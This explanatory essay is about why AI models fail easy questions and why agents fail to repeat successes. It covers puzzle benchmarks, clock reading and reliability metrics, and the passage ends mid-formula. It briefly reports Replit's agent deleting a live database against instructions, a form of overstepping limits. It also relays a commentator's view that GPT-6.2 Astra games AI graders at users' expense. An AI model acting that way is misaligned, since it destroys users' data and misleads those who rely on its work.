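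In their study of planted errors, Aravindan and Kejriwal also tested newer models by inserting irrelevant remarks into correct working, such as that a girl's favourite number is 19 in a problem where 19 is also her age. GPT-5.2 got 99% right with or without the remarks, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each scored one percentage point higher with them. This is encouraging, but irrelevant facts may be harder to ignore in the question than in the working, because school problems seldom include facts the solver does not need. Small changes also still cause trouble outside mathematics, as in Kelly and colleagues' picture questions.

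### The dispute over Apple's puzzles

In June 2025, researchers at Apple claimed to have found a point beyond which reasoning models fail completely. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used puzzles because they could make them harder without changing the rules and could check every move with software. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of n discs from one of three pegs to another. The player may move only one disc at a time and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. To free the largest disc, the player has to move the n − 1 discs above it to the spare peg, and later move them all again to put them back on top. If M(n) is the smallest number of moves:

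- M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1
- M(n) = 2ⁿ − 1

Five discs need 31 moves, eight need 255 and ten need 1,023.

Shojaee and colleagues gave each model 25 attempts at every puzzle size and allowed the main models up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. On easy puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models, or better, and used fewer tokens. Reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty, but both types scored close to zero on hard ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, writing out its reasoning, solved the Tower of Hanoi almost every time with five discs but began to fail at eight. DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, solved 18.2% of the puzzles with eight discs and almost none with nine.

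Two further results seemed to suggest that the models were not failing only because they ran out of tokens. As the puzzles approached the size at which a model failed, it wrote less reasoning, although it had plenty of tokens left. When the researchers put a complete method for solving the puzzle in the prompt, the model still failed at about the same size, even though it only had to follow the method. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current approaches may be meeting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

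Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely with Claude Opus, blamed the design of the experiments. His first objection is that a list of moves for 13 discs, at about 10 tokens per move, takes some 82,000 tokens, which is over the token limit. The list would fit for smaller puzzles, and Lawsen acknowledges that most models failed well before the limit. He suggests that they chose to stop, and quotes one that broke off "to avoid making this too long".

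His second objection is that some of the puzzles had no solution. In the river-crossing puzzle, N actors and their N agents have to cross in a boat that holds k people, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), another re-examination of the puzzles, gives the condition for a solution as k ≥ 4 or N ≤ 2k − 1. The Apple team used a three-person boat for six or more pairs. With k = 3, at most five pairs can cross, so the models received zero on puzzles that had no solution.

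Lawsen also changed the prompt, asking several models to write a program that prints the 32,767-move solution for 15 discs. They did so with "very high accuracy" in fewer than 5,000 tokens, although he ran too few trials to give a reliable success rate.

Shojaee and colleagues responded by removing the river crossings with six or more pairs and the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 discs. In their revised paper, they write that the larger river crossings have different "puzzle dynamics", but these puzzles cannot be solved. They still defended their main result by looking more closely at where the models went wrong. In the eight-disc puzzle, the first illegal move typically came at about move 40 of 255. Stopping early would leave the list of moves incomplete, but it wouldn't explain an illegal move near the beginning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed at the river crossing with three pairs, which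 takes only 11 moves, and usually went wrong after about four.

Chance, another possible explanation, seems not to account for the failures. Models normally choose each token partly at random, and Lawsen calculated that a model with 99.99% accuracy per token has less than a 37% chance of writing 10,000 tokens, roughly the length of a ten-disc solution, without an error. But at that rate, a model would make about one mistake per 1,000 moves, far fewer than the Apple team observed. The Apple team also ran DeepSeek-R1 with the randomness turned off, and it failed on the Tower of Hanoi slightly earlier than before.

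The evidence therefore supports the narrower finding that reasoning models of early 2025 could not reliably carry out a long, exact procedure by writing down each step, and that some failed on short puzzles too. It does not establish a fundamental barrier. Models that failed to use a method correctly at one problem size in 2025 might do better with later training, and the theory gives no reason to expect a fixed limit as long as the model has room to write.

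Lawsen's program is weaker evidence for reasoning than it looks, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise and the models had almost certainly seen the solution many times. Familiarity may also explain why they could make a hundred correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but only four in the river crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that examples of the larger river crossings are rare on the web. Lawsen suggests that such differences arise because each move in the Tower of Hanoi is easy to work out, while other puzzles require a search among many possible moves. Both explanations could be true, and testing models on newly invented puzzles of each type would help to separate them.

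If the model can use tools, the Tower of Hanoi is not a counterexample to the strong claim that AI can do any task a person can clearly describe. A user who wants the solution for 15 discs does not care whether the model lists the moves itself or writes a program to generate them. The Apple team excluded tools because they wanted to study the model's own reasoning. The failures would matter more in work that involves many exact steps but is hard to turn into a program, such as applying a long set of written rules to a case in which every rule requires some judgement.

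### How much the 2026 review proves

A February 2026 review by Song and colleagues sorts failures by the type of reasoning involved and by the type of failure. The reasoning types are informal (everyday and social judgements), formal (logic, mathematics and code) and embodied (space and physical objects). The failure types are fundamental failures, which come from the way the models work and affect many tasks; limitations, which affect a particular field; and robustness problems, in which a small change to the question changes the result.

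One fundamental failure is the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned in training that A is B often cannot answer questions that depend on B being A. Researchers first described it in 2023 and attribute it to training that always predicts text in one direction. Other failures in the review resemble human biases, such as giving too much weight to whatever comes first. The review also covers social reasoning. Older models such as GPT-4 struggled with tests of whether they understand that another person holds a false belief. Newer models pass many of the standard tests but still fail when the wording changes slightly.

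Most of this evidence is from 2023 to 2025, and some of it is out of date. The review gives o1 and o3-mini as examples of state-of-the-art models in its discussion of physics and science. OpenAI announced o1 in 2024 and released o3-mini in early 2025, so both were at least a year old when the review appeared. The review is also a collection of failures, so it cannot show how common they are.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has criticised the reasoning of deep learning systems since at least 2012, draws a much stronger conclusion in *LLM “reasoning” continues to be deeply flawed*. He reads the review as showing that even the latest reasoning models have major problems, despite close to a trillion dollars of investment. He thinks the industry should turn to alternatives to large language models. He also discloses that Noah Goodman, who co-wrote the review, once worked at Marcus's start-up.

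The review cannot support the part about investment, because it does not compare old and new models on the same tests. Where such comparisons exist, they show large changes. In Aravindan and Kejriwal's study, a planted arithmetic error lowered the smallest model's score by 58 percentage points but did not lower the scores of two of the largest. Of the benchmarks that Deveci and Ataman collected, those on which a model had passed 80% mostly tested logic and common sense, mathematics, general knowledge and reading. These are close to the abilities that Marcus says are missing. Song and colleagues do not share his conclusion. They explicitly leave open whether language models reason as people do, and they describe ways to reduce most of the failures.

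Marcus could reply that high benchmark scores prove little. Deveci and Ataman would partly agree, since they doubt that passing a benchmark shows a general ability to reason. They cite studies in which models did badly on longer or combined problems. But those studies include Dziri's work on GPT-4, *GSM-Symbolic* and *The Illusion of Thinking*, so this evidence comes from much the same older models as the review's.

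His interpretation is most convincing for counting. Song and colleagues class miscounting as a fundamental failure that also affects reasoning models, and trace it mainly to how models split text into tokens and track their positions. They argue that fixing it may require a different architecture. The problem persists even in the best models, which occasionally make mistakes with the coffee mugs.

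## Why do systems that solve hard problems miss easy questions?

In 2026, the physicist Suvrat Raju and a colleague asked other researchers for small, unpublished results in theoretical physics, each of which would take a leading expert about a day to work out. They turned 50 of them into a test called TheoPhysEval. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49, at an average computing cost of less than $3 per correct answer, according to unwire.hk's *GPT-6 Astra 做未公開物理題 50 題答對 49 題兼挑出人手答案錯處* (2026). The team first scored the model at nearly 90%, but it found small mistakes in some of the physicists' own answers.

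That is a success rate of 98%. A newer version of the model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 97.8% on Humanity's First Exam, Google DeepMind's test of everyday questions like the one about the coffee mugs. The scores are not strictly comparable, because the model could use the web and other tools for the physics problems but not for the everyday questions. Still, the error rates are similar, and we would expect a person who can do physics research to make fewer mistakes when counting mugs.

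### The same accuracy, different failures

A model that scores 97% might be slightly unreliable at everything or hopeless at a few things. Comparing pass@k (at least one success in k attempts) with pass^k (success in all k) helps to tell these cases apart. Suppose that on any single attempt the model has a probability pᵢ of solving task i, and that the attempts are independent. Then, averaging over all the tasks:

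- pass@1 = average of pᵢ
- pass@k = average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ
- pass^k = average of pᵢᵏ

The table shows three models with the same accuracy on a single attempt.

| What the model does | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves 97% of tasks and never solves the other 3% | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Always solves 94% of tasks and solves the other 6% half the time | 97% | 99.6% | 94.4% |
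| Solves every task 97% of the time | 97% | over 99.99% | 88.5% |

For the model in the middle row, pass@4 is 0.94 + 0.06 × (1 − 0.5⁴) = 0.996, and pass^4 is 0.94 + 0.06 × 0.5⁴ = 0.944.

Asking the first model the same question again does not help, but users can learn which tasks to avoid. The third model can fail on any task, but asking it three times and taking the most common answer would remove nearly all its mistakes. An ordinary accuracy score does not show which of these models a company is selling.

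The true probabilities are unknown, so researchers estimate them from repeated answers. If a model answers a question n times and gets it right c times, the usual estimate of pass^k is the share of all possible groups of k answers that contain no mistake. This is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With six answers and k = 4, a single mistake lowers the estimate from 1 to 5/15, or one third. Pass@4 is still 1, because any four of the six answers include at least three right ones.

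### How Humanity's First Exam works

Kelly and colleagues began with popular social media posts about new models making elementary mistakes. They added questions from public lists of failures and from elementary reasoning exams to make a trial set of 500. From this set they identified 23 separate skills, such as counting objects, naming colours and following strict formatting rules. Then they wrote new questions, called seeds, that each tested one skill.

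Each seed question for Humanity's First Exam had to be easy to explain and solvable by common sense, and a leading model's failure on it had to look absurd. At least one of five models also had to get it wrong at least once in four attempts. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. This stage took place in May and June 2026 and produced 321 seed questions, and the finished exam uses 136 of them. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that at least three of four human raters answered each of these 136 correctly.

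Each seed prompt has three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic. The exam has 544 prompts, including the variants, and covers 20 of the 23 skills. Google publishes 112 of the prompts and keeps the rest private to limit contamination. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models without web search or code and collected six answers per prompt.

Under the main measure, family pass^4, a model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four prompts correctly on each of four attempts, for a total of 16 correct answers. Faisal describes the more lenient measure, family pass@4, as solving a family at least once. Kelly and colleagues call the difference between the two scores the Family Reliability Gap.

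The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single attempt and 100% on family pass@4, but averaged only 85.8% on family pass^4. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest family pass^4 score at 92.4%, 7.6 percentage points below its family pass@4 score. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest of the five at 80.5%. Outside the top five, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, and the weakest of the 18 models scored 18.6%. Because there were only 136 families, Astra's score has a margin of error of about five points either way, so small differences between the leaders mean little.

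### What the scores show

Faisal concludes that leaderboards that reward a single correct answer overrate models that are "brilliant once and unreliable twice". But the best models are more consistent than you would expect from their accuracy alone. If Astra's mistakes had fallen at random across the prompts, its chance of giving 16 correct answers in a row would have been 0.978¹⁶, or about 70%. It did so for 92.4% of the families, so most of its mistakes must be in a small number of families. Astra is therefore more like the model in the middle row of the table than the one in the bottom row.

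It is harder to tell whether Astra has the skill those few families require. Its perfect family pass@4 suggests that it does, since it got each family right at least once, but some of these questions have so few plausible answers that a model could get them right by luck. Suppose a model can see that about four mugs have no steam but cannot tell exactly how many, and picks three, four or five at random. The chance that at least one of four guesses is right is 1 − (2/3)⁴, or about 80%. Luck is a much less likely explanation when the answer is a list of five colours.

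People's results suggest that the exam is less elementary than its name implies. Faisal reports that the human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, seven points below Astra. If a person had a 90.8% chance of answering each prompt correctly, they would have a 68% chance of getting all four in a family right on one attempt each. The average does not show whether people's mistakes were careless ones they would notice on a second look. But on this evidence, the best models no longer make more mistakes than people on such questions. The models' mistakes are still strange, both in which questions they miss and in that they can miss the same one repeatedly.

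Astra's error rate on easy questions in general is probably lower than the 2.2% it had on this exam, because the selection of seeds removed questions that none of five models missed. The filter was not especially harsh, since each model had four attempts, giving 20 chances for a mistake on each question. A question that every model got right 97% of the time would still have had a 46% chance of getting through.

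### Trouble with pictures

Errors of visual perception account for 73% of the wrong answers, partly because 316 of the 544 prompts include an image. But prompts with an image were also about twice as likely to produce a wrong answer as prompts without one. Misjudged positions, directions or paths made up 31% of the wrong answers and miscounted objects 23%, according to Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*.

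One of the public prompts shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word, in order. The answer is green, yellow, white, blue and blue. The model has to read each word, find its third letter and name that letter's colour rather than the colour of the one next to it. A model that did this correctly for 99% of words would get all five right only 95% of the time.

Kelly and colleagues found that giving models more time to reason helped far less with visual perception than with text and symbols, probably because of how models take in pictures. Typically, an image encoder divides the picture into small patches and turns each into a list of numbers, which the model processes together with the words of the question. The model then reasons in text. If the encoder has failed to distinguish the steam over one mug from the background, the model can write several pages about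 the mugs without recovering that detail. With a written question, it can copy out the relevant words, work through them one at a time and check the result. A tool that enlarged part of the picture might help, but the models had none in this exam.

Reading clocks is a simpler test of the same weakness. Alek Safar's ClockBench consists of 720 questions about 180 pictures of analogue clocks in 36 designs. Safar made all the pictures from scratch so that they would not overlap with training data. At its launch in September 2025, the best of 11 models read 13.3% of the clocks correctly, while five people averaged 89.1%, according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*. By April 2026, GPT-5.4 could read about half of them, compared with 90.1% for people, according to figures from Stanford University's 2026 AI Index cited in Agarwal (2026), *AI models can correctly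 read analogue clocks only 50% of time*. GPT-5.4 is older than the GPT-6 models, so the gap may have narrowed further since then.

Some reasoning models have done worse at reading clocks than their ordinary counterparts. An older leaderboard on ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark* page lists two versions of Qwen 3-VL, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The ordinary version scored 39.4%, and the one trained to reason at length scored 14.4%. GPT-5 Chat scored 32.8%, while GPT-5 with a high reasoning setting scored 11.1%. Differences of more than 20 points on 180 clocks are too large to be chance. But the two versions in each pair also differ in their training, so the results do not prove that thinking longer makes a model see less well. GPT-5.4 got its much better score with a high reasoning setting, so the earlier models' low scores were not a general effect of reasoning.

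To read a clock, a model has to find the hands, work out where they point and turn this into a time, according to IPTC (2026), a research centre at Madrid's Universidad Politécnica. Working out where the hands point seems to cause at least some of the trouble. *How AIs Fail at Reading Clocks*, a post on the independent blog synthsentience, reports that models read a pointer almost perfectly when its tip reaches the label, but much less accurately when it stops short. On most clocks, the minute hand nearly touches the numerals but the hour hand doesn't, so a model has to extend the line of the hour hand to read it. The same problem is likely to occur with speedometers, compasses and pressure gauges, according to the blog.

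These errors matter because someone who gives a system a photograph of a gauge may have no reason to expect one, especially if the system has just solved a difficult equation. Conde, a researcher on another clock-reading study, told IEEE Spectrum (2025) that "we cannot take model performance for granted". Similar errors could do more harm in medical images or self-driving cars, according to the article. Those fields often use specialised systems, though, and a chatbot's score on clocks is a poor guide to how well those systems work.

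### The jagged frontier

Researchers call this uneven pattern of strengths and weaknesses the "jagged frontier". The frontier is the boundary between what a model can and cannot do, and it is jagged because two tasks that look equally hard to a person may lie on opposite sides of it. Kelly and colleagues trace the term to a 2023 study by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and others, who gave some management consultants access to GPT-4. On typical consulting tasks, those with access worked faster and produced better results. But on a task the researchers had designed to be beyond the model's abilities, consultants who used GPT-4 were more likely to get the answer wrong than those who worked without it. The consultants could not tell that this task was beyond the model, and some relied on its answer.

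The frontier looks jagged partly because people judge difficulty by their own effort. Most adults can count mugs without thinking about how they do it, but they need years of study to understand a page of physics. Human effort is a poor guide to how much calculation a task requires, because the human visual system does a lot of processing that people never notice. The term "jagged" describes a real danger for users, but it does not explain why the model fails.

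The results from Humanity's First Exam also fit poorly with the idea of a boundary, because the best models solved every family at least once, so no family is clearly beyond them. It is more accurate to think of a current model as having a separate chance of success on each question. That chance is close to 100% for most questions and considerably lower for a few, and it is hard to tell from outside which questions those few are.

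### Possible causes

One proposed cause is that models read text in tokens. A word such as "strawberry" may reach the model as two or three tokens rather than ten letters, so the model does not directly receive the individual letters it has to count. This convincingly explains spelling mistakes and some counting mistakes, which Song and colleagues' review also attributes partly to tokens. It would also explain why more reasoning helps with text, since a model can write out the letters one by one and count them. But it does not explain why models miscount mugs in a photograph, and such mistakes are much more common on this exam than mistakes with text.

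For pictures, the most obvious possible cause is the image encoder. Extra reasoning helps only a little, as one would expect if the encoder had lost the necessary detail. The blog's finding about pointers is more ambiguous. The encoder may have failed to record the exact angle of the hour hand, or it may have recorded the angle while the rest of the model learned a shortcut, such as choosing the numeral nearest to the tip. Researchers could find out by training a small, simple program to read the time directly from the encoder's output. If it succeeded on clocks that the full model misread, the encoder had recorded the necessary information and the rest of the model had not used it. The rise from 13.3% to about half on ClockBench in seven months suggests that developers can reduce the problem without giving up on this kind of model.

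A third explanation is that models do best at what companies train them to do. Companies train reasoning models largely by rewarding correct answers to problems that software can check, especially in mathematics and programming, where the models have improved most. The physics problems also had definite answers, but so do questions about mugs and clocks, and checking a number is easier than checking a derivation. If training rewards are the cause, companies must have put less effort into pictures of everyday objects, perhaps because customers pay more for code. Google says models have made significant progress on the exam within six months, which fits this explanation but would also fit a general improvement in image encoders.

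Rewards may have another side effect, according to the commentator thezvi. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, he writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has extreme difficulty working out what the user wanted, and that it is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. A model rewarded by AI graders during training could learn to satisfy them at the expense of its users. This is one commentator's impression, not a test result, though he adds that most feedback on the model has been negative. Sam Altman has conceded that OpenAI has "more work ahead of us on making the models nice to work with".

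None of these explanations accounts for all the failures, and each suggests a different remedy. Tools that spell out words or enlarge pictures could reduce failures of the first two kinds without changing the model. If neglect in training is the main problem, companies can fix the failures that people report, but only one type at a time. Models should then do well on mugs and clocks within about a year but still fail on easy questions that nobody has tried yet.

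## Does an agent that succeeds once succeed again?

An agent's mistakes can be harder to undo than a wrong answer to a question, because the agent may already have acted on them. In 2025, Replit's programming assistant deleted a live database although its instructions forbade this. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites this case and others to argue that an agent's accuracy on a benchmark reveals too little about how it will behave at work. Suppose an airline's agent gets the same refund request five times, approves it three times and refuses it twice. A benchmark that runs the request once will record a success or a failure by chance.

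Even when a test is repeated, the average score may not show that an agent's results on individual tasks have changed. *ComponentBench* (2026) tests agents on parts of web pages, such as sliders. GPT-5 mini scored 52.5% on 278 tasks in both of two runs, but 17.3% of the tasks had a different outcome the second time. About 24 tasks went from failure to success, and as many went from success to failure.

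### How to measure reliability

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University studied how engineers assess aircraft, nuclear reactors, cars and industrial plants. They found four concerns common to all these fields (consistency, robustness, predictability and safety) and devised twelve measures of them for AI agents.

Consistency is about whether repeated runs of the same task turn out the same way. If an agent solves a task in a share p of its runs, the variance of the results is p(1 − p), which is highest, at 0.25, when p is one half. To get the outcome consistency, the researchers divide the variance by this maximum and subtract the result from 1:

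- 1 − p(1 − p)/0.25 = 1 − 4p + 4p² = (2p − 1)²

An agent that solves a task in 4 of 5 runs has p = 0.8 and scores 0.36. One that solves it in 3 of 5 scores only 0.04. An agent scores 1 if it succeeds every time or fails every time, because the measure is designed to exclude whether the results are right. The agent's overall score is its average across all tasks. An earlier preprint contained a mistake in this calculation, so the findings below come from the current version, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026.

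Running each task only five times makes agents look somewhat more consistent than they are. An agent that succeeded at random half the time should score 0, but it would average 0.2 because five runs can't split evenly between successes and failures.

Robustness is whether an agent still succeeds when the conditions change but the task stays the same. One measure is the agent's accuracy on reworded requests divided by its accuracy on the original ones, capped at 1. If rewording lowers accuracy from 80% to 72%, the agent scores 0.9.

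An agent is predictable if its stated confidence helps people decide when to trust it. The main measure of predictability is 1 minus the average squared difference between the agent's confidence and the result, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. On a single task, an agent that is 90% confident loses 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong.

In this study, safety means only that failures do limited damage. The researchers multiply the chance that an agent breaks a rule by the average severity of its violations, then subtract the product from 1. Severity ranges from 0.25 for minor violations to 1 for serious ones. An agent that breaks a rule in 10% of tasks, with an average severity of 0.5, scores 0.95. The researchers leave safety out of the overall reliability score, which averages the other three measures, because an average could hide a rare disaster.

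### Fifteen models, two benchmarks

The Princeton team tested 15 models, counting two settings of GPT-5.2 separately. The oldest, such as GPT-4 Turbo, date from early 2024, and the newest, such as GPT-5.5, from mid-2026. The team used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 tasks that require browsing the web, working with files and reasoning in several steps. In τ-bench, an agent handles customer service for an airline, where it talks to a simulated customer and can change bookings or issue refunds.

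In 2025, Cuadron and colleagues found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous descriptions. Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26, but also compared the results with those on the full set. Accuracy was much higher on the clean tasks, and so was predictability for nearly all the agents. An agent that confidently solves a task looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Consistency did not reliably improve, which makes sense because an agent that gives the right answer five times and is marked wrong each time still has a perfect consistency score.

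Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers also tested the agents on five paraphrases of each request, with tools that failed 20% of the time, and with changes to details such as date formats and data field names. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was.

The results still varied when random token selection was turned off in the models that allowed it. Computers round numbers slightly differently depending on how they group their calculations, and this grouping can change with how busy the server is. If two tokens are almost tied, a rounding difference can decide which one the model writes. A different word early on can then lead an agent to search for something else or open another file.

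### Small gains in two years

Accuracy rose quickly over those two years, but the overall reliability score rose only a little. It improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, perhaps because GAIA's more open-ended tasks can go wrong in more ways. Consistency improved little. Even the newest models often failed at tasks they had solved in another run, and they used widely varying amounts of computing for the same task.

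Some differences between runs are harmless. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) tested six models from 2024 and 2025 on the same 19 small office tasks, ten times each. The models usually chose the same tools in the same order but varied the details, such as search terms. Variation in the details had no clear link to failure, but runs failed more often when the choice and order of tools varied. Where the sequence of tools was most stable, 90.2% of runs were correct, compared with 61.2% elsewhere. The details varied most when the request was deliberately vague, so clearer requests can make agents somewhat more consistent.

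The Princeton team found that most models coped well with tool faults and changed formats, but many did worse when a request was reworded. The newest models handled rewording modestly better. A likely reason for the difference is that a failed tool usually returns an error message, which prompts the agent to try again. An agent that handles "cancel my subscription" correctly but misreads "end my plan" gets no such warning.

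A smaller experiment, *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026), found less difference between the effects of faults and rewording. It tested agents on 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Agents using Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model, succeeded in 96.9% of runs with the original requests. When Gupta reworded the requests and added irrelevant remarks and corrections, the success rate fell to 88.1%, or 14 more failures in 160 runs. For the simpler of the two agent designs, faults and changed requests each lowered the success rate by 7.5 percentage points. With so few tasks and only two runs per condition, the experiment cannot show which does more harm, but it confirms that changing the wording can turn successes into failures.

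Other parts of reliability improved more clearly. Rabanser and colleagues report that recent models' confidence matches their accuracy more closely, although on GAIA these models are no better at telling their own successes from their failures. Recent models also break fewer of the airline's rules. The most common violation is still charging or refunding the wrong amount.

### What the consistency score can hide

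The lack of progress in consistency is less discouraging than it sounds, because an agent's consistency score can fall as the agent improves. An agent that never solves a certain task scores 1 on it. If a newer model solves it in 4 of 5 runs, the score drops to 0.36, even though the newer model is more useful. Average consistency could therefore stay flat for two years while agents went from always failing at many tasks to usually solving them. The same effect may partly explain why small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Rabanser and colleagues instead attribute this to larger models having more ways to solve a task, which makes them vary more between runs.

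Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of measures is subjective. They also respond to the objection that reliability needs no separate study because sufficiently capable agents will be reliable anyway. They accept that an agent that is always right is also perfectly consistent, but reply that current agents are far from perfect and that researchers keep writing harder benchmarks. Until agents are perfect, two can have the same accuracy even if one fails the same tasks on every run and the other's failures vary between runs.

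This is a good reason to measure consistency, but it doesn't show that consistency fails to improve as agents become more capable. To test that, it helps to look at how often an agent succeeds again after succeeding once.

Another objection is that consistency is not always desirable. Someone who wants party ideas does not want the same ones every time. The researchers reply that users can weight each measure to suit their purpose, or leave it out.

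Their other limitations are harder to answer by argument. They used only two benchmarks, with one harness for each, and relied on a language model to judge safety. Turning off random token choice may also have made the agents look more reliable than they are in ordinary use. Newer studies help address some of these limitations.

### Newer agents

In *ShellBench*, Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models in five harnesses between 7 and 20 November 2026. They wrote 100 everyday tasks, guided by more than 10 million real requests to AI assistants. In one task, the agent has to choose a restaurant for four people with different allergies, a limited budget and little time. It has to find the relevant facts among 180 files, some of them out of date. Each agent tried every task three times at each of three levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 53,100 runs.

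On average, the agents succeeded in 44.4% of single attempts. They solved 61.2% of tasks at least once in three attempts and 28.2% all three times. GPT-6 Astra, the best model, succeeded in 62.5% of single attempts. It solved 75.1% of tasks at least once and 48.8% all three times, so its results varied between attempts on about a quarter of the tasks.

For some of the models, the last column of the table shows the chance that, after one success on a task, the agent's other two attempts also succeed. This is the share of tasks the agent solves all three times divided by its success rate on single attempts.

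| Model | Single attempts that succeed | Tasks solved all three times | Chance that a success holds in the other two attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.5% | 48.8% | 78% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58.7% | 44.8% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.0% | 29.4% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 37.9% | 18.5% | 49% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.1% | 7.5% | 36% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.8% | 8.5% | 45% |

The more capable models repeat their successes much more often. The Princeton formula shows a smaller difference on these tasks, 0.77 for Astra and 0.71 for the average agent, because it also counts repeated failure as consistent. Repeating a success is the kind of reliability that matters most to users, and it seems to improve with capability, though even Astra fails to repeat about one success in five.

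Koc and colleagues passed an attempt only if it met every requirement of the task, which lowers these figures. In the restaurant task, 522 of 531 attempts chose the right restaurant, but only 152 passed. The user had also asked for the files behind the decision, and most of the other attempts failed only because they did not name them all. Without the requirements about naming sources and dealing with outdated information, Astra's success rate on single attempts rises from 62.5% to 74.7%.

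The grading is also inconsistent. A language model graded 90 of the 100 tasks. When Koc and colleagues had it grade the same 40 pieces of work repeatedly, it both passed and failed 6 of them, so some of the differences between an agent's runs must come from the grader. But this is unlikely to explain why strong models repeat their successes so much more often than weak ones, since the same grader assessed them all.

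The results also show that the Princeton team's use of one harness per benchmark is a limitation. The average success rates of the five harnesses ranged only from 42.9% to 45.2%, but the choice of harness made a large difference to some models. GPT-6.1 Sol solved 50.0% of tasks all three times in a harness called Hermes and only 35.0% in Claude Code. Several of the researchers help maintain OpenClaw, which had the highest average, but its lead over the next three was at most 0.2 percentage points.

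*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of the trouble with judges by using Terminal-Bench, where software tests check the result of work on a computer's command line. The study took the first run of each task as the recorded score and checked whether the other runs, usually four, had the same result. Five models had 180 recorded successes between them, and in 68 of those cases the model failed at least one of the other runs. This happened with 13 of Claude Opus 5.5's 47 successes and 21 of Claude Fable 5.1's 43.

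On Terminal-Bench, the share of tasks with changing results fell from 36% for Claude Opus 5 to 27% for Opus 5.5, and from 42% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 30% for GPT-6.1 Sol. But on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional tasks, the share rose from 22% for Opus 5 to 38% for Opus 5.5. None of these differences is large enough to rule out chance.

Estimates of an agent's consistency can change when the experiment is repeated. Sediqin and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 five times on 87 tasks from Agents' Last Exam and found that its result changed from run to run on 25% of them. When they repeated the experiment with 50 of the same tasks, the figure was 46%. Five runs are enough to show that an agent is unreliable, but too few to measure precisely how unreliable it is.

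These results are a more serious problem than the coffee-mug questions for the strong claim that AI can do any task a person can clearly describe. The best models now answer nearly all the mug questions correctly, but they still fail at a substantial share of ordinary errands, even ones they have completed before.

### With and without someone to check

How much a failure matters depends on what happens next. Suppose a job takes a person m minutes, checking an agent's work takes c minutes, and the agent fails at a share f of its jobs. If the person redoes every failed job, the average time per job is c + f × m, so the agent saves time when:

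- c < (1 − f) × m

Astra's failure rate on ShellBench was 37.5%. If a person checks the agent's work and redoes the failures by hand, a job that takes 30 minutes by hand and 5 minutes to check will take them an average of 5 + 0.375 × 30, or about 16 minutes. If checking takes 20 minutes, the average rises to about 31 minutes, slightly longer than doing the job without the agent. An agent that fails often can still be useful if its mistakes are easy to spot. Rabanser and colleagues think this is why programming assistants became popular despite their faults, since programmers usually review the code before using it.

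The calculation assumes the person notices every mistake. If they miss one in ten, about 38 of every 1,000 jobs will still go wrong, compared with 375 if nobody checks.

When nobody checks an agent's work, the cost of a failure matters more than the time saved. Suppose an agent that pays invoices saves 5 euros of staff time whenever it gets one right, and loses 1,000 euros whenever it pays one twice. It saves money overall only if it pays twice in fewer than about one in 200 cases. Current agents may make such mistakes far more often. In a ShellBench task about freight charges, 40% of attempts recommended a duplicate or incorrect payment. A careful clerk could catch such a recommendation before any money was paid.

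A company can't always make up for an agent's inconsistency by running it several times and taking the most common result, as it could if the agent only had to answer a question. If the agent pays an invoice on every run, three runs will pay it three times. The company would need a copy of its systems for trial runs, or a rule that holds back every payment until the runs agree.

Companies may also be wrong to assume that customers will check what an AI system tells them. Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could buy a full-price ticket for a flight to a family funeral and claim a discount afterwards, which the airline's policy did not allow. When he took the case to a tribunal in British Columbia, the airline argued that he should have verified the chatbot's advice elsewhere. The tribunal held the airline responsible for the advice and ordered it to pay damages.

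## Why does success fall as tasks get longer?

The simplest explanation is that a longer task gives an agent more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a task takes n steps, the agent gets each step right with probability p however the others went, and any mistake ruins the result. Its chance of success is then pⁿ. With 99% accuracy per step:

- 10 steps: 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90%
- 100 steps: 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%
- 500 steps: 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.7%

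The formula also gives the number of steps that an agent can complete with a chosen success rate s:

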